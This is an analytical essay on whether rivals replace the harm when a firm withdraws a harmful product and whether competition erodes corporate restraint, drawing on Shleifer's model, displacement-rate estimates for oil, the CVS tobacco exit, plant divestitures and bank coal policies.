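# Whether Competition Erodes Corporate Restraint on Harmful Products

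## The claim that restraint is useless when rivals will sell

Companies that sell harmful products often argue that if they stopped, a competitor would serve the same customers and the harm would continue. Roger Carr, chairman of the British arms maker BAE Systems, told shareholders in May 2019 that it was better for Britain to support Saudi Arabia than for somebody else to do so "who may not seek to influence outcomes", according to *Bombs bring peace, arms dealer tells shareholders*, a hostile report in the left-wing Morning Star. *The Morality of Markets*, by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), lists doctors who overprescribe opioids, bribe-payers, bankers and livestock farmers among those who use the same reasoning. The oil company Shell argued before the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) that if it sold less fuel, another supplier would sell that fuel instead.

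Such statements depend on a factual claim, that rivals really would fill the gap. They also tend to appear alongside a broader suspicion that competition itself makes companies behave worse. People often treat the two as one claim, though evidence for one doesn't support the other.

### Restraint, harm and competition

Restraint here means a firm's choice to give up profit by not selling a product that harms others, or by limiting it or making it safer. A company that drops a product because nobody buys it shows no restraint, because it gives up no profit. The sacrifice can be of current profit alone, so a firm that gives up sales now because it fears a later lawsuit still shows restraint.

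For this purpose, a product is harmful mostly because of its negative externalities, the costs that fall on people who are not party to the sale. Bombs and petrol exhaust both harm such people. Opioids fit this definition less well, since much of the harm falls on the patient. Dewatripont and Tirole cover such cases by giving three reasons why a buyer might prefer the less scrupulous supplier: the harm may fall on outsiders, the buyer may give in to a temptation that he later suffers for, or he may not know what he is buying. The argument about rivals requires some such preference, because if customers disliked the harmful version, the firm that refused to sell it would gain business.

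Competition is harder to measure. Economists commonly look at the number of firms in a market, how readily customers switch when one firm raises its price, and how easily new firms can enter. They also look at a result of competition, the markup, which is the gap between price and unit cost. If a product costs 8 to make and sells for 10, the markup is 2. As a share of the price, that is 0.2, which is called the Lerner index.

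These measures can give different results. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may compete hard on price, while twenty banks may profit comfortably from customers who never switch. A single ferry company may keep its fares low because another operator could start a service next month. The measures can even move in opposite directions. When a website makes prices easy to compare, customers switch more, margins shrink and the weaker shops close, leaving fewer firms but fiercer competition. Markups can mislead too. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but its price has to cover the cost of writing it, so its Lerner index is high even where rivals compete hard. A finding that "more competition" worsened or improved conduct is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure the researcher used. Dewatripont and Tirole, for instance, use the term to mean that customers respond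 more strongly to price, whatever the number of firms.

### Two separate claims

The replaceability claim is that a firm's restraint achieves nothing because rivals will supply the same harm. This is a claim about consequences, and testing it means comparing, in the existing market, what happens if the firm sells with what happens if it withdraws. The erosion claim is about behaviour: stronger competition makes firms restrain themselves less. To test it, one compares how firms act under weaker and stronger competition. Either claim can be true without the other, as four invented cases show.

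| | Competition erodes restraint | Competition does not erode restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals replace the harm** | A shoe factory refuses to hire children. Its orders go to factories that do hire them, and as prices fall its owner gives in too. | A pacifist who owns a machine shop turns down weapons work. Another shop takes every order, but she would refuse however many shops there were. |
| **Rivals do not replace the harm** | A mill owner pays for a filter out of his own income and sells as much cloth as before, so the river is cleaner. Cheap imports then cut his income, and he stops paying. | The same mill stands upstream of neighbours who can sue. The filter costs less than the damages would, so it stays in place when the price of cloth falls. |

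The claims are connected in one case. If an owner cares about the total amount of harm in the world and believes that rivals will make up for whatever she withholds, she has no reason to withhold it. Stronger competition then weakens her restraint if it makes replacement more likely. This reasoning does not apply to an owner who cares only about the harm her own company causes. Dewatripont and Tirole allow for both kinds of owner, and their main result about competition and ethics holds even in markets where rivals do not replace withheld sales, which is a good reason to keep the claims separate.

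People use the replacement excuse, "if I don't, someone else will," to justify a harmful act. The excuse relies on the replaceability claim but goes further, since someone might accept that a rival would have done the same thing and still blame the person who did it.

The replaceability claim can be truer of one of a company's activities than of another, as in the Shell case. The environmental group Milieudefensie asked the court to order Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, including those its customers cause when they burn its products. About a third of those customer emissions came from oil and gas that Shell had produced, and the rest came from fuel it bought from other producers and resold. Shell said it could comply just by reselling less, and that the fuel would still be sold and burned without Shell's involvement. Its economic expert pointed to Enron, a big energy trader whose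 bankruptcy in 2001 affected the spot oil market for only a few months. Milieudefensie answered that Shell's trading arm also ships, stores and finances fuel, and that nobody could take all this over immediately.

The Hague Court of Appeal sided with Shell on resale, reasoning that a rival who took over the sales could rent the ships and storage, if necessary from Shell. But the judges also remarked that other companies absorb a cut in production less easily than a cut in sales, so their reasoning does not extend to a firm that leaves its own oil in the ground. They found only that Milieudefensie had not shown that rivals would replace less than all of Shell's lost sales. They had already rejected the claim separately because climate science gives no fixed reduction percentage for a single company. The Dutch Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026, when Shell repeated that the order "is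 not effective". Chambers' legal guide *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027.

Carr's remark about Saudi Arabia goes further than Shell's defence, because he suggested that a replacement supplier would be worse and might not try to steer the customer at all. If he were right, withdrawal would be harmful, not just useless, but showing this would require separate evidence about who the next supplier would be. Governments make similar arguments. After Congress voted in 2019 to halt the supply of American weapons to the Saudis and the Emiratis, the Trump administration replied that someone else would sell to them. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, traces that reply to a fear that buyers will drift towards hostile powers, and considers the argument flawed because it exaggerates the risk.

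### What might hold a firm back

The erosion claim combines several claims, because firms restrain themselves for different reasons, and competition may weaken some of those reasons and strengthen others.

Start with the owners' conscience. Acting on it costs money, and competition leaves owners with less money. Then again, when margins are thin, each sale they turn away is a smaller sacrifice. Customers can pull either way. If they will pay more for a cleaner product, then the easier it is for them to switch, the more a dirty firm has to lose; if they only want the lowest price, easy switching punishes the careful firm. Workers may refuse harmful jobs or demand extra pay for doing them, and they can do so more readily when other employers are competing to hire them. (Investors may do something similar by accepting a lower return from a company they approve of.)

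Liability, the prospect of paying damages, does not obviously depend on the number of rivals, although a firm near bankruptcy has little left for a court to take. Competition's effect on reputation is more ambiguous. A good name is worth protecting only if future sales will be profitable, and competition reduces that profit, but it also lets disappointed customers switch to a rival.

The last item is slack profit, which is profit beyond what a firm needs to stay in business. It is more a means of restraint than a motive for it. A firm with plenty of slack profit can follow its owners' consciences or give in to protesters, but a firm without it may be unable to do either. Competition affects slack profit more directly than the other items, which is probably why much of the case for the erosion claim rests on it.

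### Does commerce civilise or corrupt?

*Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (Hirschman, 1982) traces the history of both the suspicion that markets damage morals and the opposite view. In the mid-eighteenth century, educated opinion mostly held that trade made people gentler. Montesquieu wrote that commerce "polishes and softens" barbaric ways, the historian William Robertson repeated him almost word for word, and Condorcet and Thomas Paine made similar arguments. David Hume and Adam Smith credited commerce with encouraging hard work, frugality, punctuality and honesty.

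Few of these writers explained how it was supposed to happen. The most detailed account Hirschman could find was in a trade manual by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704. Ricard thought that a merchant learns to be honest because he must be to succeed, and that he avoids scandal for fear of damaging his credit. This is roughly how an economist would now describe the reputation mechanism. Ricard conceded that the merchant's virtue might be partly show.

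The opposite view also had supporters across the political spectrum. Conservatives around Lord Bolingbroke complained in the 1730s that money was dissolving older social bonds. Coleridge blamed the distress of 1817 on an "Overbalance of the Commercial Spirit", and Marx and Engels wrote that capitalism eroded love, family and patriotism. In the twentieth century, Joseph Schumpeter argued that capitalism encourages a critical habit of mind that people would eventually turn against capitalism itself. The economist Fred Hirsch added in 1976 that markets depend on truthfulness, trust and restraint inherited from earlier societies, and deplete them without renewing them.

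Hirschman complained that the two camps had hardly ever answered each other. Later scholars have not settled the dispute. *Moral Views of Market Society*, by Fourcade and Healy, found his rival views still present in recent research, including a third view that markets have only feeble effects on society. Part of the difficulty is that the old dispute compares a society built around markets with one that is not. Whether a firm with ten rivals behaves worse than a firm with two is a narrower question. A person could agree with Montesquieu that commerce civilizes people and still fear that more competition makes firms behave worse.

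### Shleifer's five practices

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, a short paper that later work often starts from, the economist Andrei Shleifer (2004) argued that people blame greed for conduct that competition helps to spread. He assumed that a business owner values ethical behaviour as a "normal good", something people buy more of when their income rises and less of when it falls. If rivals cut their costs by doing something objectionable, the market price drops. The owner's income drops with it, so he is willing to spend less on behaving ethically.

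Suppose a workshop owner could earn 100,000 a year by employing children but earns 90,000 by employing only adults. His scruple costs him a tenth of his possible income. Rivals then hire children and lower their prices, until he could earn 30,000 with children or 20,000 without. The scruple still costs him 10,000, but that is now a third of his possible income, so he is more likely to hire children. If further competition causes the adults-only workshop to lose money, he has to hire children or close.

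The second of Shleifer's five practices, after child labour, was corruption, and he distinguished two kinds of bribe. A firm that pays a customs officer to overlook a tariff saves money and can undercut honest importers, so competition spreads the practice, and neither party has a reason to report it. A firm that has to bribe an official for a permit it was already entitled to faces higher costs and has good reason to complain. Officials who had to buy their posts will press for both kinds. Basu later modelled the cost-saving kind in *When Competition Corrupts*, and in that model honest firms disappear once the market becomes competitive enough.

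His third and fourth practices, very high executive pay and the manipulation of reported earnings, come from the stock market bubble around 2000. When investors misjudge what companies are worth, an executive who can talk up the share price helps the firm raise capital cheaply, so firms bid against each other for such people. Manipulating earnings has the same effect on the share price, and a company that refused to do it risked a takeover by one with more expensive shares. The fifth practice, the spread of commercial sport, research and online teaching at universities, brings in revenue instead of cutting costs, and universities need that money to compete for staff and students.

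These examples illustrate a mechanism, and Shleifer did not measure how much of any practice competition explains. Firms compete for customers in the first two examples, but in the others they compete for executives, capital, or professors and students, so counting the sellers in a product market would miss much of the competition he describes. He also did not claim that all five practices are harmful on balance, and he pointed out that for some poor families the alternative to child labour is hunger. His argument does not depend on the replaceability claim, because the workshop owner gives in when he can no longer afford to act on his scruple, whether or not doing so would have spared any child.

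Shleifer doubted the usual remedies. Customers might eventually pay more for shoes made without child labor, but a subcontractor that gives up child labor before then will go out of business. Persuasion and boycotts work on competitors with money to spare, such as Nike, which profits from its famous name, or universities with large endowments. Shleifer wrote, "The richer the competitor, the more it will pay for being ethical." Regulation works poorly where the state is weak.

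Even so, Shleifer thought competition was likely to promote ethical behaviour in the long run, because it drives innovation and growth, and richer societies spend more on ethical conduct, both through private purchases and through government enforcement. He also cited the economist Benjamin Friedman's work to argue that people's moral views become less tribal as they grow richer. This is consistent with the first half of the paper, since competition can put pressure on a particular owner this year while it enriches the whole country over decades. But Shleifer didn't estimate how long the second effect takes to outweigh the first, and better enforcement in the future doesn't help people who are harmed before then.

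## How much of the withdrawn supply rivals replace

Whether a scruple like that of Shleifer's workshop owner spares any child depends on how rivals respond, which economists have a standard way of estimating. The displacement rate, L, is the share of a firm's withdrawn supply that rivals replace. If a firm stops selling 100 units a year and its rivals sell 70 more than they otherwise would have, L is 0.7 and total sales fall by 30. The replaceability claim is strictly true only when L is 1.

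L depends on how strongly sellers and buyers react to price, which economists measure as elasticities. A supply elasticity of 2 means that sellers offer 2% more when the price rises by 1%. A demand elasticity of -0.5 means that buyers purchase 0.5% less when the price rises by 1%. People who badly need a product or have no substitute for it hardly react to price, so their demand elasticity is close to zero.

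### From a price rise to a displacement rate

Take a market in which people buy Q units a year, and suppose that a small firm withdraws q of them. At the old price, buyers now want more than the remaining firms are selling, so the price goes up. Let p be the rise as a fraction of the old price, s the supply elasticity of the rivals, and d the demand elasticity without its minus sign. Rivals then sell about s × p × Q more units, and buyers purchase d × p × Q fewer. The price stops rising when the two responses together close the gap:

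s × p × Q + d × p × Q = q

The first term is what the rivals add. Dividing it by q gives the displacement rate:

L = s / (s + d)

Suppose people buy 10,000 tonnes of a product a year, and a firm that sells 150 of those tonnes stops. The supply elasticity is 1 and the demand elasticity is -0.5. A 1% price rise leads rivals to sell 100 more tonnes and buyers to purchase 50 fewer, which closes the gap of 150. So L, the share that rivals replace, is 100/150, or 2/3, and total sales fall by the remaining third of the withdrawn amount.

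The share of withdrawn supply that rivals replace doesn't depend on the size of the market. Even a small firm's withdrawal reduces total consumption. It barely raises the price, but every buyer in the market faces that increase, and their small reductions add up to a fixed share of what the firm withdrew.

L is lower for a large firm because its rivals supply less of the market to begin with. *Quantity restrictions and price discounts on Russian oil* (2022) gives the price rise when a supplier with a given market share cuts back. With the elasticities in the example, a supplier with 40% of the market would face an L of about 0.55 instead of 0.67. If such a supplier cuts back only slightly, it can even raise its profit, and so sacrifice nothing, because it earns the higher price on everything it still sells.

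Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) derive the same formula for crude oil in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*. They add the condition that the firm must withdraw something it would otherwise have sold at a profit. Closing an oil well that was about to close anyway changes nothing, whatever L is. The formula counts only units, so it leaves out the possibility that a rival's unit does more harm than the one it replaces.

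### When replacement is complete

The formula gives an L of exactly 1 in two cases. In the first, rival supply is perfectly elastic, meaning that rivals can sell any extra amount at the existing price. The price therefore does not rise, and buyers have no reason to cut back. In the second, demand is perfectly inelastic, meaning that buyers purchase the same amount at any price, so rivals replace all of the withdrawn supply.

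Prest and colleagues consider both perfectly elastic supply and perfectly inelastic demand implausible for crude oil. Pumping more oil means turning to costlier wells, and drivers eventually respond to fuel prices. Supply is much closer to perfectly elastic in fuel resale, which Shell argued about in The Hague, because another trader can resell the same fuel at much the same price.

### What limits rivals and slows them down

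Rivals may be unable to expand production because their factories are already at full capacity. A patent can stop them from making the product until it expires, though they may be able to sell something similar. They can also be limited if only a few people know how to do the work, unless those people move to a rival when their employer withdraws.

Buyers face obstacles too, which the formula misses because it treats a unit as the same product wherever people buy it. If the only shop in a village stops selling cigarettes, the price in the next town doesn't change, but the trip takes time. Some purchases also depend on habit or impulse. *People over Profits*, a study of American shops that chose to stop selling tobacco, cites research finding that smokers who live close to tobacco outlets have a harder time quitting, and that shop displays trigger the urge to smoke. A smoker who no longer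 passes a display may not go elsewhere to buy cigarettes.

How much of the withdrawn supply rivals replace depends heavily on the product. Trade after Russia's invasion of Ukraine gives some idea of the differences, though in that case buyers withdrew, not sellers. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) reports that the countries opposing Russia cut their purchases of its crude oil by roughly 2 million barrels a day, and that buyers in Asia and Oceania took about 1.8 million of those barrels, replacing about 90% of the lost sales. The paper calculates only this crude oil figure directly. It assumes lower replacement rates for gas and still lower rates for specialised inputs, citing wartime disruptions in neon and palladium.

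Rivals may take time to replace the withdrawn supply, even if they eventually replace all of it. Suppose a factory that makes 100 harmful units a year closes, and rivals need two years to build the capacity to replace it. From the third year onwards, L is 1 and the closure no longer reduces annual sales. But people have bought 200 fewer units by then, and unless they buy extra later to compensate, the harm from those units is avoided. In general, the number of units averted is the sum of q × (1 - L) over the years, using each year's value of L. Using only the final value would wrongly imply that the closure achieved nothing.

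If a harm needs to happen only once, such as the publication of a dangerous recipe, delaying it does not reduce it. The delay helps only if people are safer in the meantime or can use the time to prepare. This is also the main issue with delaying AI development.

Oil supply is slow to respond. *What is the effect of EU's fuel-tax cuts on Russia's oil income?* (2022) reports that new conventional fields take several years to bring into production. Within a year, extra oil can come only from storage, producers who were holding back for political reasons, shale, or additional wells in existing fields. The paper cites six studies with supply elasticities between 0 and 0.27 over that period. However, slow supply does not guarantee a low L, because buyers are also slow to respond. People keep their cars for years after petrol becomes more expensive. If the supply and demand elasticities are both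 0.05, L is one half, the same as if both were 0.5.

### Oil left in the ground

Economists have applied the formula to oil more thoroughly than to most harmful products, partly because politicians who favour drilling have often said that foreign producers would replace every barrel left in the ground. Energy economists call this "perfect substitution". *How limiting oil production could help California meet its climate goals* (Stockholm Environment Institute, 2018) estimates that producers elsewhere would replace between 0.4 and 0.8 of each barrel California did not produce. World oil consumption would therefore fall by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels, mostly outside the state.

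SEI compared this with other estimates, including those from the US Department of the Interior, the Council on Foreign Relations and researchers at Berkeley. Across these studies and SEI's own earlier work, consumption fell by an average of half a barrel for each barrel withdrawn. If California phased out half of its production, about 100 million barrels a year, SEI expected global emissions to fall by 8 to 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Erickson, Lazarus and Piggot (2018) also used California as their case study in *Limiting fossil fuel production as the next big step in climate policy*, and concluded that the state could cut global emissions substantially just by issuing no more permits for new wells. Severin Borenstein, an economist who criticised the idea, agreed that replacement is "almost certainly less than one-for-one", as SEI pointed out in its reply to him.

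Prest and colleagues later looked for better elasticities and collected 21 estimates for demand, which averaged -0.33, and nine for supply, which averaged 0.42. These averages give an L of 56%. When they drew 10,000 random pairs of estimates, the mean L was almost the same. The table shows how much L depends on the choice of elasticities. Its last two rows combine the most extreme estimates collected.

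| Source of the elasticities | Supply | Demand | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEI, low replacement | 0.2 | -0.3 | 0.40 |
| SEI, high replacement | 1 | -0.25 | 0.80 |
| Prest and colleagues, averages | 0.42 | -0.33 | 0.56 |
| Prest and colleagues, lowest L | 0.25 | -0.53 | 0.32 |
| Prest and colleagues, highest L | 0.55 | -0.12 | 0.82 |

These figures are calculations, and nobody has observed the replacement directly. Prest and colleagues note that if a well in New Mexico closes and a producer across the world pumps half a barrel more in response, no one can identify that half barrel in the data. Their result also depends on which estimates they kept. They discarded three demand estimates as implausible, and the smallest of these, -0.04, would have given an L of about 0.91.

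They also ran 1.53 million simulations, and emissions fell in almost 99% of them. The simulations test whether dirtier replacement oil could cancel the gain from burning less oil. The result isn't strong evidence against perfect substitution, because any formula with an upward-sloping supply curve and a downward-sloping demand curve gives an L below 1.

The slopes are somewhat uncertain. If the oil cartel OPEC defended a fixed price, it would replace every lost barrel, and L would be 1, but SEI thought in 2018 that OPEC had largely lost the ability to control prices through production quotas. As electric cars spread, drivers gain an alternative to petrol, which lowers L, but Prest and colleagues note that falling demand could make oil supply more elastic, which would raise L.

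An opposite argument is that rivals replace none of the withdrawn supply in the long run. In economist Harold Hotelling's classic model, producers eventually extract all their oil, so a higher price makes them pump it sooner but doesn't increase the total. Prest and colleagues reject this argument because the evidence for the model is weak and because cheap alternatives will probably leave some oil in the ground for good.

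At least one study has examined a real shutdown. The Santa Ynez Unit, a group of three offshore oil fields in California, produced roughly 11 million barrels in 2014 and stopped after a pipeline ruptured the following year. Mahdavi (2025) used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. He found that foreign imports to California's refineries rose by about 464,000 barrels a year, or 0.04 barrels for each barrel lost, an increase not statistically distinguishable from zero. He attributed the rest of the lost supply to lower demand and, to a lesser extent, more oil from Alaska.

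The 0.04 figure leaves out Alaskan oil and any extra oil that producers pump for refineries outside California. Both count as replacement, so 0.04 is not the displacement rate. The lost output was about 0.03% of world production, so almost no data would show its effect on foreign producers. Mahdavi's finding is evidence against the prediction that tankers would bring the missing barrels to California, but it provides little evidence about replacement worldwide. The Environmental Defense Center, a campaigning law firm, published the analysis on its website.

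### CVS and cigarettes

In the best-known case of a large retailer giving up a harmful product, the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 shops in September 2014. Tobacco had brought in about $2 billion a year, according to Fortune (2015). The trade publication The Robin Report put CVS's share of the American tobacco market at under 2%.

On price alone, CVS's withdrawal should have had almost no effect on total cigarette sales. Manufacturers kept making cigarettes, and other retailers, such as nearby petrol stations, could immediately order more at the usual wholesale price, so supply was close to perfectly elastic. If any of CVS's sales did not move to other shops, the likely reasons were inconvenience, broken habits and the publicity around the decision.

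Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, looked for such an effect in a panel of American households that scan everything they buy. In the summer before CVS stopped selling tobacco, 8,952 of these households bought cigarettes. Only 185 bought them exclusively at CVS, and 453 bought them at both CVS and other shops. The researchers followed the households for a year and counted those that bought no cigarettes for six months as having stopped.

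Households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely to stop buying them than households that had never bought them there (95% confidence interval 6% to 81%), after adjusting for income, earlier purchases and other differences. Households that had bought cigarettes both at CVS and elsewhere were no more likely to stop.

Even before the change, CVS-only customers bought cigarettes unusually rarely. More than two thirds of them had bought cigarettes in only one of the three summer months, and people who buy that rarely are more likely to go six months without buying any. Polinski and colleagues therefore also compared the six months after the change with the same months a year earlier. The share of households that stopped buying cigarettes rose from 17% to 27% among CVS-only households and stayed at 12% among the rest. This is a better test, but it relies on few CVS-only households,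 with 20 of 121 stopping in the earlier period and 25 of 94 after the change.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of L. Over the summer before the change, CVS sold about 2,400 packs to households that bought cigarettes only at CVS and about 6,800 to households that also shopped elsewhere. The CVS-only households, the only group that showed any effect, therefore accounted for about a quarter of CVS's cigarette sales. If an extra tenth of them stopped because of the withdrawal, about 3% of CVS's sales disappeared instead of moving to rivals, which puts L at about 0.97. The same calculation for households that bought at least three packs over the summer gives about 0.95. Both estimates leave out people who kept smoking but bought less, so the true L may be lower.

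A second analysis by Polinski and colleagues points to a much larger effect. They compared cigarette sales in 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the market with sales in three states where it had no shops. They estimated that smokers in the 13 states bought 95 million fewer packs over the eight months after the change, or about five fewer per smoker. At around $6 a pack, CVS's $2 billion a year equals about 220 million packs nationwide over eight months. A fall of 95 million would mean that rivals had not replaced over 40% of CVS's supply, which is hard to reconcile with the household figures.

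The discrepancy may come from how the 95 million figure was calculated. The statistical model allowed for both an immediate change in purchases in September 2014 and a change in the monthly trend. Relative to the earlier trend, purchases fell by a further 0.14 packs per smoker each month, which adds up to about five packs over eight months. The estimated immediate change was an increase of about half a pack a month, but the 95 million figure leaves it out because it was not statistically significant. Including it would cancel about four of the five packs and put L very roughly at 0.9. That value of L is very uncertain, but the evidence for a fall of 95 million packs is weak because it depends on leaving out the offsetting increase.

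CVS funded the study and employed all of the researchers at the time. It also ran a large advertising campaign against smoking when it stopped selling cigarettes, so neither analysis can separate the effect of ending sales from the effect of the campaign. People in households that stopped buying cigarettes may also still smoke.

*Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020) used a national telephone survey to compare smokers' behavior in counties with many CVS shops and in counties with none, before and after CVS stopped selling tobacco. Attempts to quit rose by about 2.2% in the counties with many shops. There was no significant effect in rural areas, and the balance between daily and occasional smoking did not change anywhere. These results are consistent with a small effect on people who were already close to quitting, but attempts to quit can't be converted into a number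 of packs.

Most smokers seem to have gone to another shop, and they may have taken the rest of their shopping with them. Retailers that drop tobacco can lose as much as 4% of total sales because cigarettes attract customers, according to research that the professional society INFORMS summarised in *Banning Unhealthy Products in Plea for Public Health Has Financial Downfalls* (2021). The other big pharmacies had little reason to turn these customers away. In 2017, three years after CVS stopped selling tobacco, it was still the only one of the five largest American pharmacy chains to have done so, according to *The Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption* (Ali, Neff and colleagues, 2018).

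## When careful firms leave and less careful ones take over

The displacement rate counts every firm's units as equally harmful. Roger Carr, in defending arms sales to Saudi Arabia, assumed that the next supplier would be worse. People raise the same worry when drug makers refuse to supply drugs for executions or AI companies turn down military contracts. Leakage occurs when a careful firm leaves and less careful operators take over the harmful activity. It can make leaving more harmful than staying.

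Suppose that a firm sells q units a year, that each unit does an amount of harm h, and that each unit from the rivals who replace it does h′. When the firm leaves, the harm falls by q × h, and the rivals add L × q × h′. The difference is what the firm's exit achieves:

harm averted = q × (h − L × h′)

If the rivals are as harmful per unit as the firm that left, this equals the drop in units times the harm per unit. The result is negative, meaning that leaving increases total harm, when h′ is more than 1/L times h. If L is 2/3, that happens when the rivals are more than 1.5 times as harmful per unit. If they are twice as harmful, L × h′ is four thirds of h, so total harm rises by a third of what the departing firm used to cause. If rivals replace all of the departing firm's units, total harm rises if their units are even slightly more harmful.

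The relevant h′ is that of the rivals who expand, which may differ from the industry average. If the only factory with spare capacity is also the dirtiest, using the average will make leaving look better than it is. A firm that is dirtier than the rivals who replace it does more good by leaving than L alone suggests. For some products, such as oil, h′ can't differ much from h, because most of the carbon dioxide from a barrel comes from burning it, whoever pumped it. This helps explain why dirtier replacement oil so rarely cancelled the gain in the simulations by Prest and colleagues.

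### Closing a plant and selling it

A company can get rid of a harmful plant by closing it or selling it, and either way the plant disappears from the company's accounts. Closing the plant raises the price, so customers buy a little less. After a sale, the same machines go on making the same goods under another name, so the sale itself doesn't push up the price or reduce how much customers buy. In effect L is 1, and the outcome depends entirely on how the new owner runs the plant.

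The table gives the total yearly harm for a hypothetical plant that makes 100 units, each doing one unit of harm, in a market where L is 2/3.

| | Others do the same harm per unit | Others do twice the harm per unit |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner keeps the plant** | 100 | 100 |
| **The owner closes it** | 67 | 133 |
| **The owner sells it** | 100 | 200 |

There are reasons to expect the buyer to be less careful than the seller. Private companies generally publish less than listed ones and have no public shareholders to embarrass them. A small company may own too little to pay for the damage it causes, so the threat of a lawsuit hardly deters it. Such a company can also outbid a more careful one because owning a dirty plant causes it less trouble, so the plant tends to go to the buyer least concerned about pollution.

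### What happened to polluting plants after their sale

Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, tested this on 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020. They measured environmental pressure on companies with an index that included coverage by rating agencies, pension fund holdings and local politics. When pressure rose by one standard deviation, companies became 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant, but only 9–31% more likely to close one or work to reduce its pollution.

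The buyers faced weaker pressure. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than the sellers to be private companies, 4.7 points less likely to have an environmental and social rating, and 5.4 points more likely to have their headquarters in a Republican county. These differences are moderate, so many plants must have gone to owners much like the old ones.

The researchers then followed each plant's toxic releases, which American law requires plants above a certain size to report, and compared them with releases from plants that weren't sold. Pollution at the sold plants did not change by a statistically significant amount. Efforts to reduce it didn't change either. A seller might keep the plants it can clean up, or a buyer might cut production elsewhere, so the researchers also added up the pollution from all the buyers' and sellers' plants. This total did not fall.

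So on average h′ was about equal to h, and the sales made little difference to the harm. They also don't seem to have prevented a cleanup that the old owners would eventually have made under pressure. In an earlier draft, Duchin and colleagues looked separately at similar plants that stayed with their owners, and those did not become cleaner either.

The finding of no change is less precise than it sounds. According to the draft, the tests could detect effects as small as 2–3% of a standard deviation. The standard deviation is probably very large, because a few plants release far more than the rest. The average release of a chemical was about 16,900 pounds a year, while the median was only 483. Even 2–3% of a standard deviation could therefore be a big change at an ordinary plant.

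Selling polluting assets can also make a company's climate record look better than it is. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Berg, Ma and Streitz (2024) studied carbon emissions worldwide after the 2015 Paris climate agreement. They estimate that sales moved assets emitting 369 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, mostly from large European firms to less prominent owners in the rest of the world. In a 2023 version of the paper, they found that large emitters had cut their emissions by 11–15% relative to less prominent listed firms, mostly by selling assets. Large emitters became 9 percentage points more likely to dispose of polluting assets, an increase of over 75%, and did so by selling rather than closing them. The researchers found no sign that these firms did more to reduce emissions in other ways.

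The 369 million tonnes are emissions that changed owners. The sales added harm only if the new owners polluted more than the old ones, and checking that requires tracking individual assets before and after a sale.

### Three oil and gas sales

In May 2022 the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, published *Transferred Emissions*, a study by Malek, Baxter and colleagues of about 3,000 oil and gas deals from the previous five years. Listed companies sold to private ones in 886 of these deals, compared with 541 in the opposite direction. Many of the deals also moved assets away from companies with climate pledges. In 2021, 62 deals moved assets from companies that had promised to limit flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at the well, to companies that had not. Another 21 went the other way, according to Portfolio Adviser's *‘Net zero’ oil firms are selling their dirty assets*.

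These counts don't measure emissions, and a pledge is only a rough guide to how a company runs its wells. The study also applied the pledges companies had in early 2022 to all the earlier deals, so a firm that made its pledge in 2021 counts as a committed seller in a 2017 deal. In most deals, neither side had made any pledge.

The Umuechem field in the Niger Delta provides the best evidence that harm can rise under a new owner. Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold their stakes in January 2021 to Trans-Niger Oil & Gas, a private Nigerian company. From 2013 until the sale, satellite data showed almost no routine flaring there. Afterwards, the field flared around 4.1 million cubic feet of gas a week, which releases somewhat over 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as a few thousand cars. The new owner also said it wanted to triple oil production in the area. If it did, the harm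 would rise further, because the company would be producing more oil than the sellers had as well as doing more harm per barrel.

Two sales in Texas are less clear. In one, Oasis Petroleum sold more than 100 wells to Percussion Petroleum in March 2021. Malek and colleagues gave this case the heading "significantly higher flaring", but their figures show no increase. Oasis had already been flaring 11.7% of its gas there, the highest rate in a group of similar producers. Percussion continued at about the same rate while flaring in the surrounding area fell by 38%. Oasis's record at these wells gives little reason to assume it would have improved along with its neighbours, though it might have.

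In the other Texas deal, Apache sold about 2,100 wells, 859 of them inactive, to a small company called Slant. Inactive wells can leak methane until someone plugs them. At its average pace over the previous ten years, Slant would need more than 120 years to plug them all, whereas Apache was on course to plug its remaining inactive wells in about nine years. This comparison was made about a year after the sale and is a projection from past plugging rates, so Slant might speed up now that it owns so many more wells.

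Malek and colleagues chose the three cases from deals they already considered risky, and write that the cases do not represent oil and gas sales in general. The Umuechem case therefore shows that a sale can lead to more pollution, but not how often it does. The larger sample of American plants suggests that the average effect is close to zero, at least for toxic chemicals.

### Banks that stopped lending to coal

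A bank that refuses a loan is more like an owner who closes a plant than one who sells it, because the borrower has to find the money elsewhere. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, found that this was not easy for coal companies, although many economists had expected it to be, on the grounds that one lender's money is as good as another's.

The researchers collected the coal policies of 82 banks and scored each from 0 to 1 by how many kinds of coal financing it ruled out. Barclays scored 0.93, while the Japanese bank MUFG, which mainly ruled out new coal power plants, scored 0.14. The researchers then looked up which banks had arranged each coal company's loans and bonds in 2009–2013, before any of the policies existed. Some companies happened to have relied on banks that later became strict, and others had not. Comparing companies of similar size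 in the same country helps to separate the effect of the policies from a general decline in coal.

A company whose exposure to banks with strict policies was one standard deviation higher borrowed about 20% less per year. Green and Vallee found no detectable shift to new lenders without such policies, and the companies did not make up the difference by issuing shares. The study may have missed some replacement lending, because the data often lack each bank's share of a group loan and omit some private lending. But the companies' total long-term debt also fell, which would not have happened if unrecorded loans had fully replaced the lost borrowing.

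After 2015, a power plant whose owner was one standard deviation more exposed to the strict banks was also 41% more likely to shut down in any given year. Before 2015, this exposure did not predict closures, which makes it less likely that the strict banks happened to have customers with failing plants.

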